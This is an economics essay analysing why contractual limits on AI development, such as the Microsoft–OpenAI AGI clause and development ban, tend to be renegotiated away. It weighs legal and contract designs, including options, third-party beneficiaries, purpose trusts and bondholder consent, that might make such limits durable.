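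Suppose an investment of i dollars creates 20√i dollars of value, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. An investor who kept all the value would invest until an extra dollar added only one dollar of value. An extra dollar adds 10/√i, which equals 1 when i is 100. The investment then creates $200 of value, leaving a surplus of $100 after its cost.

Now suppose that the investment is worthless without the partner, and that the contract does not fix how to divide the value. After the investor has spent the money, the two split the value evenly. The investor gets 10√i but still bears the whole cost, so an extra dollar of investment returns only 5/√i to the investor, who stops at 25. The value is then 100 and the surplus 75. The investor would not agree to spend the efficient 100, because half of the resulting 200 would only cover the cost.

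In the third case the investor could keep 60% of the value if the relationship ended. The investor is sure of that 60% and gets half of the other 40% by bargaining, for a total of 80%. That share is worth 16√i, so the investor keeps investing until the marginal return, 8/√i, equals 1, at an investment of 64. The value is then 160 and the surplus is 96.

| What the investor keeps if talks fail | Investment | Value created | Surplus | Investor's profit | Partner's profit |
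|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the value | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 60% of the value | 64 | 160 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| Nothing | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |

In each of these cases, the investor's share depends on what would happen if the relationship ended. Grossman and Hart emphasise that this outcome distorts investment even though it never occurs.

The table also shows why a partner might resist giving the investor a better outside option. The partner earns 50 when the investor has no alternative and 32 when the investor could keep 60%. At signing, however, the investor would gain 39 from the better option and the partner would lose 18, so both would be better off if the investor paid the partner an amount between 18 and 39.

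Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef could spend 100 to learn a special cuisine and cook it on a yacht for a tycoon who would value the meals at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will have to make a deal with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the cost of learning, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, gets 120 and learns the cuisine. The skipper is easy to replace and contributes nothing special to the meals, but the skipper's right to keep the chef off the yacht is enough to prevent an investment worth 140 more than it costs.

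A development limit is a right of this kind. The ban let OpenAI keep Microsoft out of AGI development, and it made Microsoft's alternatives worse. In the numerical example, a ban that reduces what the investor would keep outside the relationship from 60% to nothing lowers the two companies' combined surplus from 96 to 75.

If the technology improves so that every investment creates ten times as much value, the surplus is 9,600 without the ban and 7,500 with it. The ban now reduces the surplus by 2,100, a hundred times as much as before, because a more valuable technology also attracts more investment for the ban to discourage. The exact multiple depends on the square root, but the loss will grow faster than the value of the technology whenever better technology makes it worth investing more.

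Two sensible companies might still sign a ban, because both of them invest. If Microsoft had been free to use OpenAI's code to compete with it, OpenAI would have had good reason to share less. As with the power plant and the coal mine, control should go to the party whose investment matters more. Grossman and Hart's model has only two dates, but its reasoning extends naturally to a longer relationship. If OpenAI's research mattered most in 2019 and Microsoft's own research mattered much more by 2025, the 2019 terms would no longer have suited them.

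### Selling the limit

Suppose two companies sign a contract in which one agrees not to build a certain kind of AI. At signing, building it would gain that company $2 million and cost the other $5 million in lost business. The other company would want at least $5 million to waive the limit, which is more than the builder would pay, so the limit holds.

Some years later the same right is worth $50 million to the builder, and the holder would lose $20 million if the limit were lifted. Any payment between $20 million and $50 million now makes both better off. If they split the difference, the builder pays $35 million, each gains $15 million, and they lift the limit without anyone breaking a promise or behaving badly.

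Suppose also that the new system will do $100 million of harm to people outside the contract. The two companies together gain $30 million, but society as a whole loses $70 million. The harm doesn't affect the negotiation, because neither company bears it.

A stronger contract gets the holder a better price for waiving the limit, but the builder still builds. If a court would order the builder to stop, the builder needs permission and pays $35 million, as before. If a court would let it build but make it compensate the holder, it will pay no more than the $20 million it would owe. If it has only an even chance of losing in court and owing that amount, it will offer about $10 million. If the limit is unenforceable, it will offer nothing.

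| What a court would do if the company built without permission | Price of release | Builder's gain | Holder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order it to stop | $35 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Award the holder its $20 million loss | $20 million | $30 million | $0 |
| Award $20 million, with an even chance | $10 million | $40 million | −$10 million |
| Nothing | $0 | $50 million | −$20 million |

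These figures leave out legal costs. The company builds in every row and the joint gain is always $30 million, but enforceability decides who gets it. At signing, when building would cost the holder $5 million and earn the builder $2 million, the clause need not be enforceable to prevent building. The holder could pay the builder between $2 million and $5 million not to build.

Writing the rules for future changes into the contract does not help much either. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, studied how far parties can fill the gaps in a contract by agreeing in advance on a procedure for revising it. They found that the parties' freedom to rescind the contract and negotiate a new one severely restricts which procedures will work. If two companies agree to end a limit, they can end its revision procedure in the same document.

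Reputation gives little protection here. A company that breaks a contract may lose future partners, but one that pays its partner to release it from the contract has treated that partner well, so other firms have no reason to avoid it.

### Three ways a limit gives way

The sale in the example is a joint buy-out, in which each side gives up something the other values more and both are content. The April 2026 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI fits this description best. OpenAI got out of exclusivity, Microsoft secured its payments, and the AGI trigger apparently disappeared. Neither company has published what it thought these terms were worth, so the evidence that both gained is that both signed. The announcement contains no outside deadline comparable to SoftBank's in 2025.

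A company that holds a limit on another can also be held up when it needs the other's consent for something else, and may then give up the limit even though removing it leaves the two companies worse off overall. Suppose that lifting a limit would bring one company 12 and cost the holder 20, so no sale makes sense. But the holder needs the other company's signature on a corporate restructuring worth 60 to it. If the holder has cash, it will pay for the signature and keep the limit, but if it has none, it will give up the limit instead, losing 20 to provide a benefit of 12. Hart discusses a similar failure in a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in which a manager without money cannot buy an investor off.

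OpenAI was in a similar position in 2025, when it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure or it would lose SoftBank's money. Microsoft consented in an agreement that also ended the ban on Microsoft's own AGI work. The published record contains no threat by Microsoft to refuse, and OpenAI's board could still have declared AGI. The timing and terms suggest hold-up, but they would look much the same if OpenAI had stopped caring about the ban and given it up for little in return.

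The parties can also keep a limit in the contract but change what its words cover. This is easier when a term is vague, because it is hard to prove that a company has misread it in its own favour, just as it is hard for a publisher to disprove a press owner's story about a breakdown. If the contract lets one company decide how the term applies, that company can change what the limit covers without the other party's agreement and without paying anything.

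The history of the word "AGI" is only partial evidence of such reinterpretation. The reported 2023 switch to a profit-based test would have narrowed what the clause covered, but both companies would have had to agree to it, so it was closer to a buy-out than to one company reinterpreting the word on its own. OpenAI's board never used its power to declare AGI, so we don't know how Microsoft would have responded to a declaration it disagreed with.

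### Where the argument fails

The buy-out argument works only if the two parties would earn more together without the ban. A more valuable technology does not guarantee this, because a ban on competition can become worth more to its holder as the market grows. Suppose OpenAI were the only seller of advanced models and earned 100. If Microsoft entered and each then earned 40, their total would be 80, so they would keep the ban. Now suppose several other firms already sold similar models, and OpenAI earned 50 with the ban and 45 without it, while Microsoft could earn 20 by entering. Their total would rise from 50 to 65 without the ban, so they would drop the ban. A limit between two partners is therefore safest when they face little competition from other firms. Frontier AI has several strong competitors, and excluding one of them protects the others as much as it protects the holder.

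Bargaining may also cost more than the deal is worth. Grossman and Hart assume that it costs nothing and that both sides have the same information. Williamson thought bargaining between locked-in firms was often wasteful, which implies that a limit might survive because the parties could not agree on a price for removing it. The claim that limits disappear whenever removal would benefit both signatories therefore depends on easy bargaining, though Klein and colleagues' claim that dependent firms suffer does not.

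Hart later moved away from the assumption of frictionless bargaining. With John Moore, he argued that people judge new terms against the contract they first signed, and that those who feel cheated do their work badly while still meeting the contract's literal terms. He tested this with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder in an experiment with students as buyers and sellers. The item was worth 20 to the buyer and usually cost the seller 10 to supply, but sometimes cost 16. Buyers could offer a fixed price close to 10, which ruled out a trade when the cost was high, or a range from that price up to 16 and choose the exact price later. A self-interested buyer would always offer the range, but many offered the fixed price and earned more from it. Sellers with flexible contracts often retaliated against a low price, at a small cost to themselves.

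A follow-up experiment let buyers renegotiate the fixed price when the cost turned out to be high. Some sellers retaliated because they thought the new price was too low, but trade went ahead whether the cost was high or low. Resentment made renegotiation more expensive but didn't stop it. The participants were students trading for small sums, and companies negotiating over billions can tolerate much more friction. Hart also cites his work with Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka, in which ideas of fairness from an old contract can stop the parties from agreeing on a new one after conditions change, even when both would gain. Such a breakdown could preserve a limit for a while. But if bargaining costs 5 and the joint gain has risen from 4 to 30, the companies will still renegotiate.

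The last exception is a holder that cares about the limit for its own sake, or about the people it protects. Aghion and Bolton allow for a motive of the first kind in managers, who may get satisfaction from pursuing a vision for their company and cannot transfer that satisfaction to an investor. In the earlier example, the builder can pay at most $50 million and the holder would lose $20 million in business. If the holder also counts 30% of the $100 million harm to outsiders as its own loss, it will need at least $50 million, which leaves no gain to share from a sale. At any higher percentage the limit stays. The holder can care less about outsiders than about itself, but it has to care quite a lot, and whoever signs amendments on its behalf has to share the concern. OpenAI put such a concern into its charter in 2018 but agreed in 2025 to end the ban on Microsoft's AGI work, although its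 directors may not have thought that ending the ban would endanger anyone outside.

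## The case that better design can make a limit hold

On the design view, better drafting could have avoided the Microsoft–OpenAI contract's vague definition of AGI and OpenAI's exposure to Microsoft's veto, and made the limits harder to amend. Economists have worked since the 1980s on clauses that might solve these problems.

### Making private knowledge count

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed that a contract can depend on facts that the parties can observe but a court cannot verify. The court only has to enforce the rules of a procedure in which one party makes a report, the other accepts or challenges it, and a challenged party chooses between two options. The drafters pick the options so that a liar and an honest party would choose differently.

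*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which a seller has one item, worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer. Both know the value but neither can prove it, and they want the buyer to pay the true value. The buyer reports a value of 14 or 10 and pays that amount, unless the seller challenges a report of 10. If the seller does, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then either buy the item for 6 or refuse it. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller must also pay 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

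| What the buyer gains after paying the fine | Item worth 14 | Item worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys it for 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Refuses, and takes an even chance of getting it | 7 | 5 |

A buyer who has lied about an item worth 14 will accept the offer, because accepting gives 8 and refusing gives 7. The seller will challenge the lie, because doing so brings in 15 instead of 10. The liar ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, and would have had 0 by telling the truth. If the item is worth 10, a challenged buyer will refuse, and the seller will lose 4 on the challenge. The seller therefore challenges only lies, the buyer tells the truth, and nobody pays a fine.

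Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, extended the method to events that nobody could describe at signing. The parties need only foresee the range of gains and losses they might face. When the time comes, one of them describes the available actions and what each is worth, and the other can challenge the description. The power plant and the coal mine would not have had to think of ash in advance, because either could have brought it up ten years later under the same procedure.

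This works only for facts that affect what the parties want. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a widget that comes out blue if the worker tried hard and red if the worker shirked. Nobody cares about the colour, so a liar and an honest party would make the same choice between any two offers. If the parties did not foresee the colour when they signed, they cannot use it later. The danger an AI model poses to outsiders is the same kind of fact when neither company would bear the harm. Microsoft's choice between two offers could reveal how much it expected to earn from a model, but not how much damage the model might do to other people. A contract with a trigger based on danger would have to describe that danger in advance and provide some outside means of proving it, such as the expert panel of October 2025.

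### Small doubts and cancelled fines

The procedure also needs both parties to be certain of the facts. Aghion and colleagues suppose that each receives a slightly unreliable signal of the item's value, and that the buyer's signal is far more reliable than the seller's. If the buyer knows that the item is probably worth 14 but reports 10, a seller who received a high signal but expects honest reports will conclude that the signal was wrong, and will not challenge. The buyer can predict this, so honest reporting breaks down however small the doubt is. With another pattern of errors, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always reports 10 and the seller never objects.

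*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, responds by considering a narrower class of doubts, on the grounds that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does. But in laboratory experiments, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, found that the procedure failed to produce honest reports in a substantial number of cases even when buyers and sellers had perfect information. Engineers at two AI companies, arguing over whether a model can do most jobs, would have much less information.

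The parties can also renegotiate. Suppose the buyer lies about an item worth 14, the seller challenges, and the buyer pays the 9. If the buyer then refuses the item, the seller owes another 9 to the third party. Both would rather keep that money, so they cancel the seller's fine and split the 9. The buyer ends up with 2.5 by refusing, compared with −1 by accepting, and so refuses. The seller also ends up with 2.5, less than the 10 it would get by not challenging, and so never challenges. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that renegotiation interferes with their procedure "in a fundamental way". According to Göller, in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup*, a 2007 analysis by Joel Watson found that contracts can achieve least when the parties can renegotiate after going through the procedure.

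Maskin and Tirole offer several remedies. The parties could register the contract publicly and carry out the procedure before an arbitrator. They could also agree that any second contract is void and that whoever produces evidence of one collects a large penalty from the other. In the earlier buy-out example, each company gained $15 million from lifting the limit. If reporting a secret release paid $40 million, each would do better to report it, so neither would risk signing one. Maskin and Tirole note Hart's objection that the two could route the forbidden deal through a middleman, whose contract with each company would be a first contract and so would not trigger the penalty.

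Existing law gives the parties easier ways out. Schmitz (2005) describes registering contracts with a court as an institutional change that some economists propose. Ordinary courts let two companies openly cancel a contract, including its penalty clause, and tend to strike down penalties that far exceed the likely loss. Edlin and Hermalin, in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, warn that the best contract may contain terms that judges would see as punitive and refuse to enforce. A company with the right to enforce a limit can also decline to sue, which leaves no second contract for anyone to produce.

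### Protecting the party that invests

Other economists accept that the parties will renegotiate and try to control how they do it. In *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994) propose a contract that sets what happens if talks fail and gives one side all the bargaining power. The side without bargaining power then receives what it would get if talks failed, so the drafters can choose that fallback to reward its investment properly. The other side keeps all the remaining gain, so it also has reason to invest.

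Drafters can shift bargaining power by making delay expensive. A company that has deposited $10 billion, refundable without interest, loses about $1.4 million for each day of talks if it could have earned 5% a year elsewhere. If OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft had contained a fallback formula for converting Microsoft's profit rights into shares, Microsoft could not have gained much by refusing to agree in 2025, and SoftBank's deadline would have put less pressure on OpenAI.

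Option contracts are simpler. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, show that if a court can verify delivery, the contract only needs to set one price for delivery and another for non-delivery, and let the seller decide whether to deliver.

Suppose a product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs the seller 80 to make, or 40 if the seller first spends 25 on better tools. The tools save 40, so they are worth buying. If the two bargain over the price afterwards and split the gain equally, a seller without the tools earns 10. With the tools, the gain is 60 and the seller's half is 30, which leaves 5 after the tools are paid for, so the seller doesn't buy them. Now suppose the contract promises 90 on delivery and nothing otherwise. The seller earns 10 without the tools and 25 with them, so the seller buys them. The buyer earns 10 either way.

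A size cap on AI models could include an option too. The company bound by the cap would have the right to end it for a fixed fee, say $20 million, so it could invest in research without fearing that the other party would demand more later. But once a model above the cap was worth $50 million to the company, it would pay the fee and build it. The option that protects the company from hold-up therefore also makes the cap easier to remove.

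Even as protection for investors, these contracts have theoretical limits. In 1999 Ilya Segal studied trades in which the parties cannot tell in advance which of many possible products they will want. If there are 100 candidates and the contract names one, it has a 1% chance of naming the right one, and otherwise the parties must bargain from scratch. As the number of candidates grows, the best possible contract becomes hardly better than none. Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) also answers Maskin and Tirole with a model in which contracts are necessarily incomplete. Both arguments assume that the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate.

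The theory is not settled. *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* argues that letting the buyer choose the version of the product and then decide whether to accept it solves the hold-up problem even in these models. In *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz ran an experiment with 490 participants on investments that benefit only the other party, where standard theory predicts that a renegotiable contract is useless. Option contracts significantly improved investment compared with having no contract. But the participants knew what they were trading, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI could not have known this in 2019.

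### Control that moves with a signal

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton proposed in 1992 that the right to decide should pass from one party to the other when a verifiable signal arrives. Suppose a founder without savings needs $100 million from an investor, who will receive all the cash the company makes. If the product succeeds, continuing brings in $100 million and gives the founder satisfaction worth another $50 million. If it disappoints, continuing brings in $40 million, and the founder's satisfaction is the same. Selling the company brings in $120 million in either case and gives the founder nothing. Counting both the cash and the founder's satisfaction, continuing is better than selling only if the product succeeds.

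An investor who always had control would sell every time, because the founder has no money to pay the investor not to. A founder who always had control would demand at least $50 million to agree to a sale after a disappointment, leaving the investor at most $70 million. If success and disappointment are equally likely, the investor would expect $85 million at best and would not put in $100 million. If control passes to the investor only after a disappointment, the investor expects $110 million and the company makes the better decision in both cases.

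In an AI contract, control over further training could pass from the managers to a safety committee when a model's training computation or test score exceeds a stated threshold. The managers could delay the transfer by keeping a model just below the threshold or by not running the test. They and the investors could also agree to delete the clause shortly before it took effect.

### When both parties want the limit gone

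Mechanisms, options and shifting control help to stop one party from exploiting the other. A limit that protects outsiders also has to survive when both parties would gain by dropping it, and these designs were not designed to ensure that. Maskin and Tirole do prove that risk-averse parties can make Maskin and Tirole's procedure work even if they can renegotiate, by replacing the fixed fine with a gamble that the challenger dreads and the other party values at zero. But the theorem assumes that no change to the contract could help one party without hurting the other. A development limit that each company would gain $15 million by lifting does not meet that condition.

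*Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore 2004) analyses contracts with the same form as a development limit, in which the parties rule out some outcomes at the start and later bargain freely over the rest. The model assumes that the parties are committed to not reconsidering the excluded outcomes, but for a limit on AI, that commitment needs explaining. Lawyers can try to supply it by requiring the consent of someone who is hard to persuade or hard to reach.

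### A contract with a third party

*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to deter a competitor from entering its market. The contract might commit the firm to producing so much that a newcomer could not make a profit. If everyone has the same information, the contract does not deter entry, because once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers will both prefer to cut output and will rewrite the contract.

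An AI company could make the same kind of promise to its staff, agreeing to pay them $60 million if it trains a model above a certain size. Suppose such a model is worth $50 million to the company. While the promise stood, the company would not build the model, and the staff would receive nothing. They would do better to cancel the promise for $10 million, and the company would then build the model and keep $40 million.

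The promise can last if one side has information that the other lacks. Dewatripont finds that the firm may then keep producing too much, because a cut in output may give somebody a reason to lie. For example, workers refuse lower pay when the firm reports weak demand, because if they accepted, the firm would always report it. The AI company's staff might likewise reject every request to exceed the cap if they could not tell harmless projects from dangerous ones. Their refusal would block harmless projects too, and the protection would weaken if the company found a convincing way to show staff its plans.

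### Consent from thousands of holders

American law already makes one kind of promise very hard to renegotiate. Under section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, which covers most publicly offered corporate bonds, a company cannot take away a bondholder's right to receive principal and interest when due without that holder's consent, even if a majority of holders agree. If 10,000 holders each demanded $10,000 to give up a right, the total would be $100 million, and a company that stood to gain only $50 million would have to leave the right in place.

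To use the rule, an AI company would have to write the limit as a promise to pay, because the Act does not give the same protection to promises about how a company behaves. It might sell bonds that require it to repay an extra $60 million of principal on a fixed date if it has trained a model above a stated size by then. A court might not accept such an unusual sum as principal. Even if it did, the company could still train a model worth more than $60 million to it and make the payment, which the bondholders would welcome. The alternative is a plain ban that only a unanimous vote of the holders can lift, but that protection would come from the bond contract, not the Act.

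Companies have found ways around reluctant bondholders. In an exit consent, a company offers to swap old bonds for new ones, on condition that holders who accept first vote to strip protections from the old bonds. Anyone who refuses is left with a weaker bond. The Delaware Court of Chancery allowed this in *Katz v. Oak Industries* in 1986. An exit consent cannot remove a right that can be changed only with every holder's consent, but the company can instead move its business out of the holders' reach. In *Marblegate v. Education Management* (2017), a federal appeals court held that the Trust Indenture Act prohibits only changes to the bonds' core payment terms without each holder's consent. The company could therefore leave the holdouts with their legal right to payment intact, but against a firm with no assets. An AI company could similarly transfer its researchers and computers to a new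 firm that had issued no bonds, unless the contract also restricted transfers.

A bankruptcy court can bind dissenting holders to a plan as well, once those voting in their class accept it by two-thirds in value and more than half in number. Bonds also mature, and the company can repay many of them early.

### A named outsider who can sue

Two companies can give someone else the right to enforce their contract. American courts distinguish an intended beneficiary, whom the parties meant to give that right, from someone who merely happens to benefit. People who would be safer if a model were not built would normally be in the second group and could not sue. A contract between an AI company and its investor could name a university institute or a safety charity as an intended beneficiary and entitle it to a court order stopping any training above the cap.

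That is not enough to prevent an amendment. Under the usual American rule, the two signatories can change or cancel the beneficiary's right until the beneficiary has relied on it, sued over it, or accepted it at the request of one of them. In English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 sets a similar rule, though the parties can write their own terms on amendment. The contract should therefore make any change void without the charity's written consent, and the charity should accept its rights on the day of signing. The contract should also name a court order as the agreed remedy, because the charity would find it hard to prove that it had lost any money.

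The companies then have to persuade or pay the charity. In the buy-out example, they gain $30 million between them by lifting the limit, so they could offer up to that much. A charity that cared only about its budget would accept a small part of it, and less than the company that originally held the limit, because the charity has no sales to lose. A charity that counted the $100 million of harm to outsiders in full would refuse even the whole $30 million. The choice of beneficiary therefore matters more than the drafting, and a charity that depends on donations from the AI industry would be a poor choice. The companies could also wait for the charity to run out of money for lawyers.

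### A trust with no beneficiaries

Maskin and Tirole cite irrevocable trusts as evidence that people sometimes bind themselves permanently. In an ordinary private trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, and American courts will sometimes let the beneficiaries end the trust early if they all agree. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries, so it has no beneficiaries who could agree to end it. Common-law courts traditionally refused to uphold such trusts unless the purpose was charitable, because nobody had standing to enforce them. Delaware and several other states now allow them by statute, with an appointed enforcer who can take the trustees to court.

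Such a trust could hold a development limit as a property right. The AI company would issue the trust a special share and write into its own charter that it may not train a model above a stated size, or change that rule, without the trust's vote. The trustees would have a legal duty to serve the trust's purpose and could not keep a payment for themselves. But if the companies offered the trust $35 million, the trustees might still sell the right, arguing that the money would pay for safety research worth more than the limit. The trust deed would therefore have to forbid a sale.

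The weak points are the amendment rules and the appointment of trustees. Founders often reserve a power to amend the deed or the charter, and investors may insist on one before funding a company they cannot otherwise control. Anthropic, which set up a purpose trust to choose some of its directors, and OpenAI, whose nonprofit foundation has special rights over its business, both had to settle who could change the rules. Even without an amendment, whoever appoints the trustees can choose people likely to agree with the company.

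A trust also cannot stop staff from leaving. In 2023 Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's staff. A special share in OpenAI would have given trustees a vote on what OpenAI trained next, but not on what the same researchers built at Microsoft.

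## The case that renegotiation is healthy adjustment

Companies often change contracts without thinking that anything has gone wrong. A customer whose sales fall asks to cancel part of an order, the supplier agrees, and the two do business again the next year. On the adjustment view, Microsoft and OpenAI did the same on a larger scale. In 2019 they wrote terms for a technology that neither understood, and they revised those terms as they learned more.

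### How manufacturers treat their contracts

The classic evidence is Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), which used interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin, to find out when manufacturers rely on contract law. By law, a buyer who orders 1,000 parts must take them all or pay the seller's expenses and lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents he asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff said they often had to accept cancellations. One lawyer's clients objected when he called a cancellation a breach, because they saw nothing wrong in it.

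Lawsuits were rare. In fiscal 1961, private contracts accounted for 2,779 of the 58,293 civil cases filed in federal district courts. Firms had other reasons to perform well. Sellers wanted repeat orders, purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers, and some buyers sent graded report cards to their suppliers' top managers.

Frontier AI lacks some of the conditions that made this work. Macaulay found easy adjustment in "non-speculative areas". He noted that buyers can test most industrial products, which leaves little room for honest disagreement about quality, but nobody had a test for AGI. Firms also relied more on contracts for large, unusual deals. When the Empire State Building changed hands for $65 million, more than 100 lawyers produced a 400-page contract.

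Macaulay also noticed that legal rights affect negotiations even when nobody mentions them, because it matters whether a firm is "demanding what both concede to be a right or begging for a favor". Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's restructuring was such a right, so the friendly tone of the 2025 announcement does not rule out hard bargaining.

### Promises without a court

A relational contract is an informal agreement that lasts because both sides value their future dealings. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, note that even General Motors' 1,700-page contract with its main union left important gaps for informal agreements to fill. A firm that insists on the written terms when they favour it can break an informal agreement without breaking the contract.

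Under the AGI clause, OpenAI's board could have declared AGI prematurely while claiming to apply the contract as written. Microsoft was relying partly on OpenAI's restraint, and it reportedly worried about a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025).

The self-enforcement condition makes precise the argument that future business keeps a supplier honest. An informal promise holds as long as the discounted value of future cooperation exceeds the gain from breaking it. Suppose two companies gain $2 billion a year by cooperating and would lose all of it after a breach. Both value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, a discount factor of 0.9. Next year's gain is then worth $1.8 billion today, the following year's $1.62 billion, and all future gains together 2 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or $18 billion. They would keep the promise if breaking it gained them $5 billion, but not if it gained them $50 billion.

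Baker and colleagues compare the two parties' combined temptation to break a promise with the joint value of cooperating, because the parties can choose how to divide that value. Suppose cooperation is worth $2 billion a year, and one company receives only $0.5 billion of it but could gain $5 billion by breaking its promise. Its future share is worth $4.5 billion, so it will break the promise. If its partner raises the share to $1 billion a year, each company's future share is worth $9 billion and the promise holds. Rewriting the contract preserves the promise in this case, which is the best theoretical support for the adjustment view. But no division of the money will help once the combined temptation exceeds $18 billion.

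### When the stakes rise

| Gains from cooperation | Value today | Enough to resist $5 billion? | Enough to resist $50 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion a year, with no end in sight | $18 billion | Yes | No |
| $2 billion a year, with a 20% chance each year that cooperation ends | $5.1 billion | Barely | No |
| $2 billion a year for three more years | $4.9 billion | No | No |
| $2 billion a year, of which $1.5 billion would continue after a breach | $4.5 billion | No | No |
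| $20 billion a year, with no end in sight | $180 billion | Yes | Yes |

Higher stakes do not always lead parties to break a promise. If cooperation becomes ten times as valuable, it can withstand a temptation ten times as large. The promise is at risk when the immediate gain from breaking it grows faster than the yearly gains from cooperating, or when each party acquires a good alternative. Microsoft has developed its own models and OpenAI has signed a contract with Amazon, so each would lose less if they split.

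Changes in the outside price can also tempt one side to break an informal agreement. Suppose a buyer values a part at $100, and the supplier could sell it elsewhere for $20 in a slump or $90 in a boom. Without an agreement, they would bargain to the midpoint, which is $60 in the slump and $95 in the boom. If they have informally agreed on $70, breaking the agreement saves the buyer $10 in a slump and earns the supplier an extra $25 in a boom. Baker and colleagues conclude that when prices vary widely enough, the buyer should own the asset that makes the part, because changes in the outside price then give neither side a reason to break the agreement.

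The adjustment and structural views therefore both imply that partners will adjust generously while the future of the relationship is worth more than the prize, but will begin to use whatever rights the contract gives them as the prize grows. Informal trust is hard to rely on when a technology might suddenly become worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What each side feels it is owed

Goodwill also depends on whether the partners think the terms are fair. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, assume that each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits. Their main model does not allow renegotiation. If a contract allows any price from $90 to $110, the buyer feels entitled to pay $90 and the seller to receive $110, so their disappointments add up to $20 whatever price they choose. If each dollar of disappointment leads a party to do 25 cents of damage,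 for example by withholding cooperation, the two lose $5 between them, which a fixed price would avoid.

Fixed terms can also cause resentment if the outside market moves. A seller who must accept $10 feels cheated when everyone else is getting $15. Hart and Moore suggest that a family planning a wedding in six months should sign with a caterer now, but that a family planning one in five years may do better to wait. The Microsoft–OpenAI limits were closer to the second case, since the ban reportedly ran until 2030. Terms that both companies accepted in 2019 could have caused resentment by 2025 even if neither had behaved badly.

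When Hart and Moore allow renegotiation, it creates ill will of its own, because a request to change one term can put everything else up for discussion. Suppose a relationship is worth 90 with one bad term and 100 without it. If the ill will from reopening talks would destroy a fifth of the 100, the partners would end up with 80, so they leave the bad term alone. They will reopen the contract only when the correction is worth more than 20. Partners who behave this way would make few changes for years and then many at once, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in October 2025. OpenAI's need for consent to its restructuring also explains the timing.

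Hart and Moore doubt that partners can freely change terms without damaging the original bargain. They note that courts are suspicious of renegotiation under pressure and often look for an objective reason, such as a seller providing an extra service at extra cost. Without such a limit, a partner could demand $1,000 for a glass of water. OpenAI had an objective reason to seek more freedom over computing, because its needs had outgrown one supplier. It is harder to find one for lifting the ban on Microsoft, except that Microsoft wanted to build AGI and was now in a position to insist.

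### Contracts that expect revision

Some companies plan for adjustment from the start. *Contracting for Innovation* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2009) studies agreements between firms that jointly develop a product they cannot describe in advance. Such a contract sets rules for sharing information and making decisions, but may not oblige anyone to buy or sell anything. As the partners learn about each other's abilities, replacing one another becomes more expensive, which discourages each from exploiting the other.

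*Braiding* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott 2010) describes how enforceable rules help informal trust to grow. It argues that courts should penalise cheating on the exchange of information, but only lightly, and should not force the partners to finish a project. It also acknowledges a body of experiments in which formal enforcement displaced goodwill more often than it strengthened it.

American weapons purchasing provides some support for the idea. Jennejohn's *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory* compares two cases. In 1862 the Navy and the builders of the warship USS *Monitor* negotiated informally, relying on personal relationships. In "alpha contracting", a method from the end of the twentieth century, the government and a chosen supplier write the requirements and the proposal together, and joint committees settle disputes. The Defense Department's own studies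 concluded that this process builds trust, even between partners who had worked together for years.

Microsoft and OpenAI shared much technical knowledge, but they did not write their limits this way. The AGI clause relied on a single declaration by one board, and the companies have not described any joint procedure for tracking how close the technology was. The expert panel of October 2025 would have begun work only after OpenAI declared AGI. A braided limit would have required regular exchanges of test results and a joint committee to decide what to do as the results changed. It would also have depended on the partners remaining hard to replace, but each company was working to make the other easier to replace.

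### The companies' reasons

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their new terms left them "better positioned than ever" to build products. In February 2026 they described their relationship as "grounded in mutual trust" and designed to leave each company room to pursue opportunities independently. When they amended the agreement two months later, they said the amendment was based on "flexibility, certainty" and delivering AI's benefits broadly, and that greater predictability would help them build and operate AI systems at scale.

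These phrases are promotional, but a serious argument supports them. Microsoft had built products for its customers on models that it could lose through an AGI declaration nobody could test. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and would earn $2 billion a year, starting next year. At a discount factor of 0.9, those earnings are worth $18 billion today, so Microsoft should build it. If there is a 20% chance each year that an AGI declaration will end the project, the earnings are worth only $5.1 billion, so Microsoft should not build it. The clause could therefore have prevented useful investment even if no declaration was ever made.

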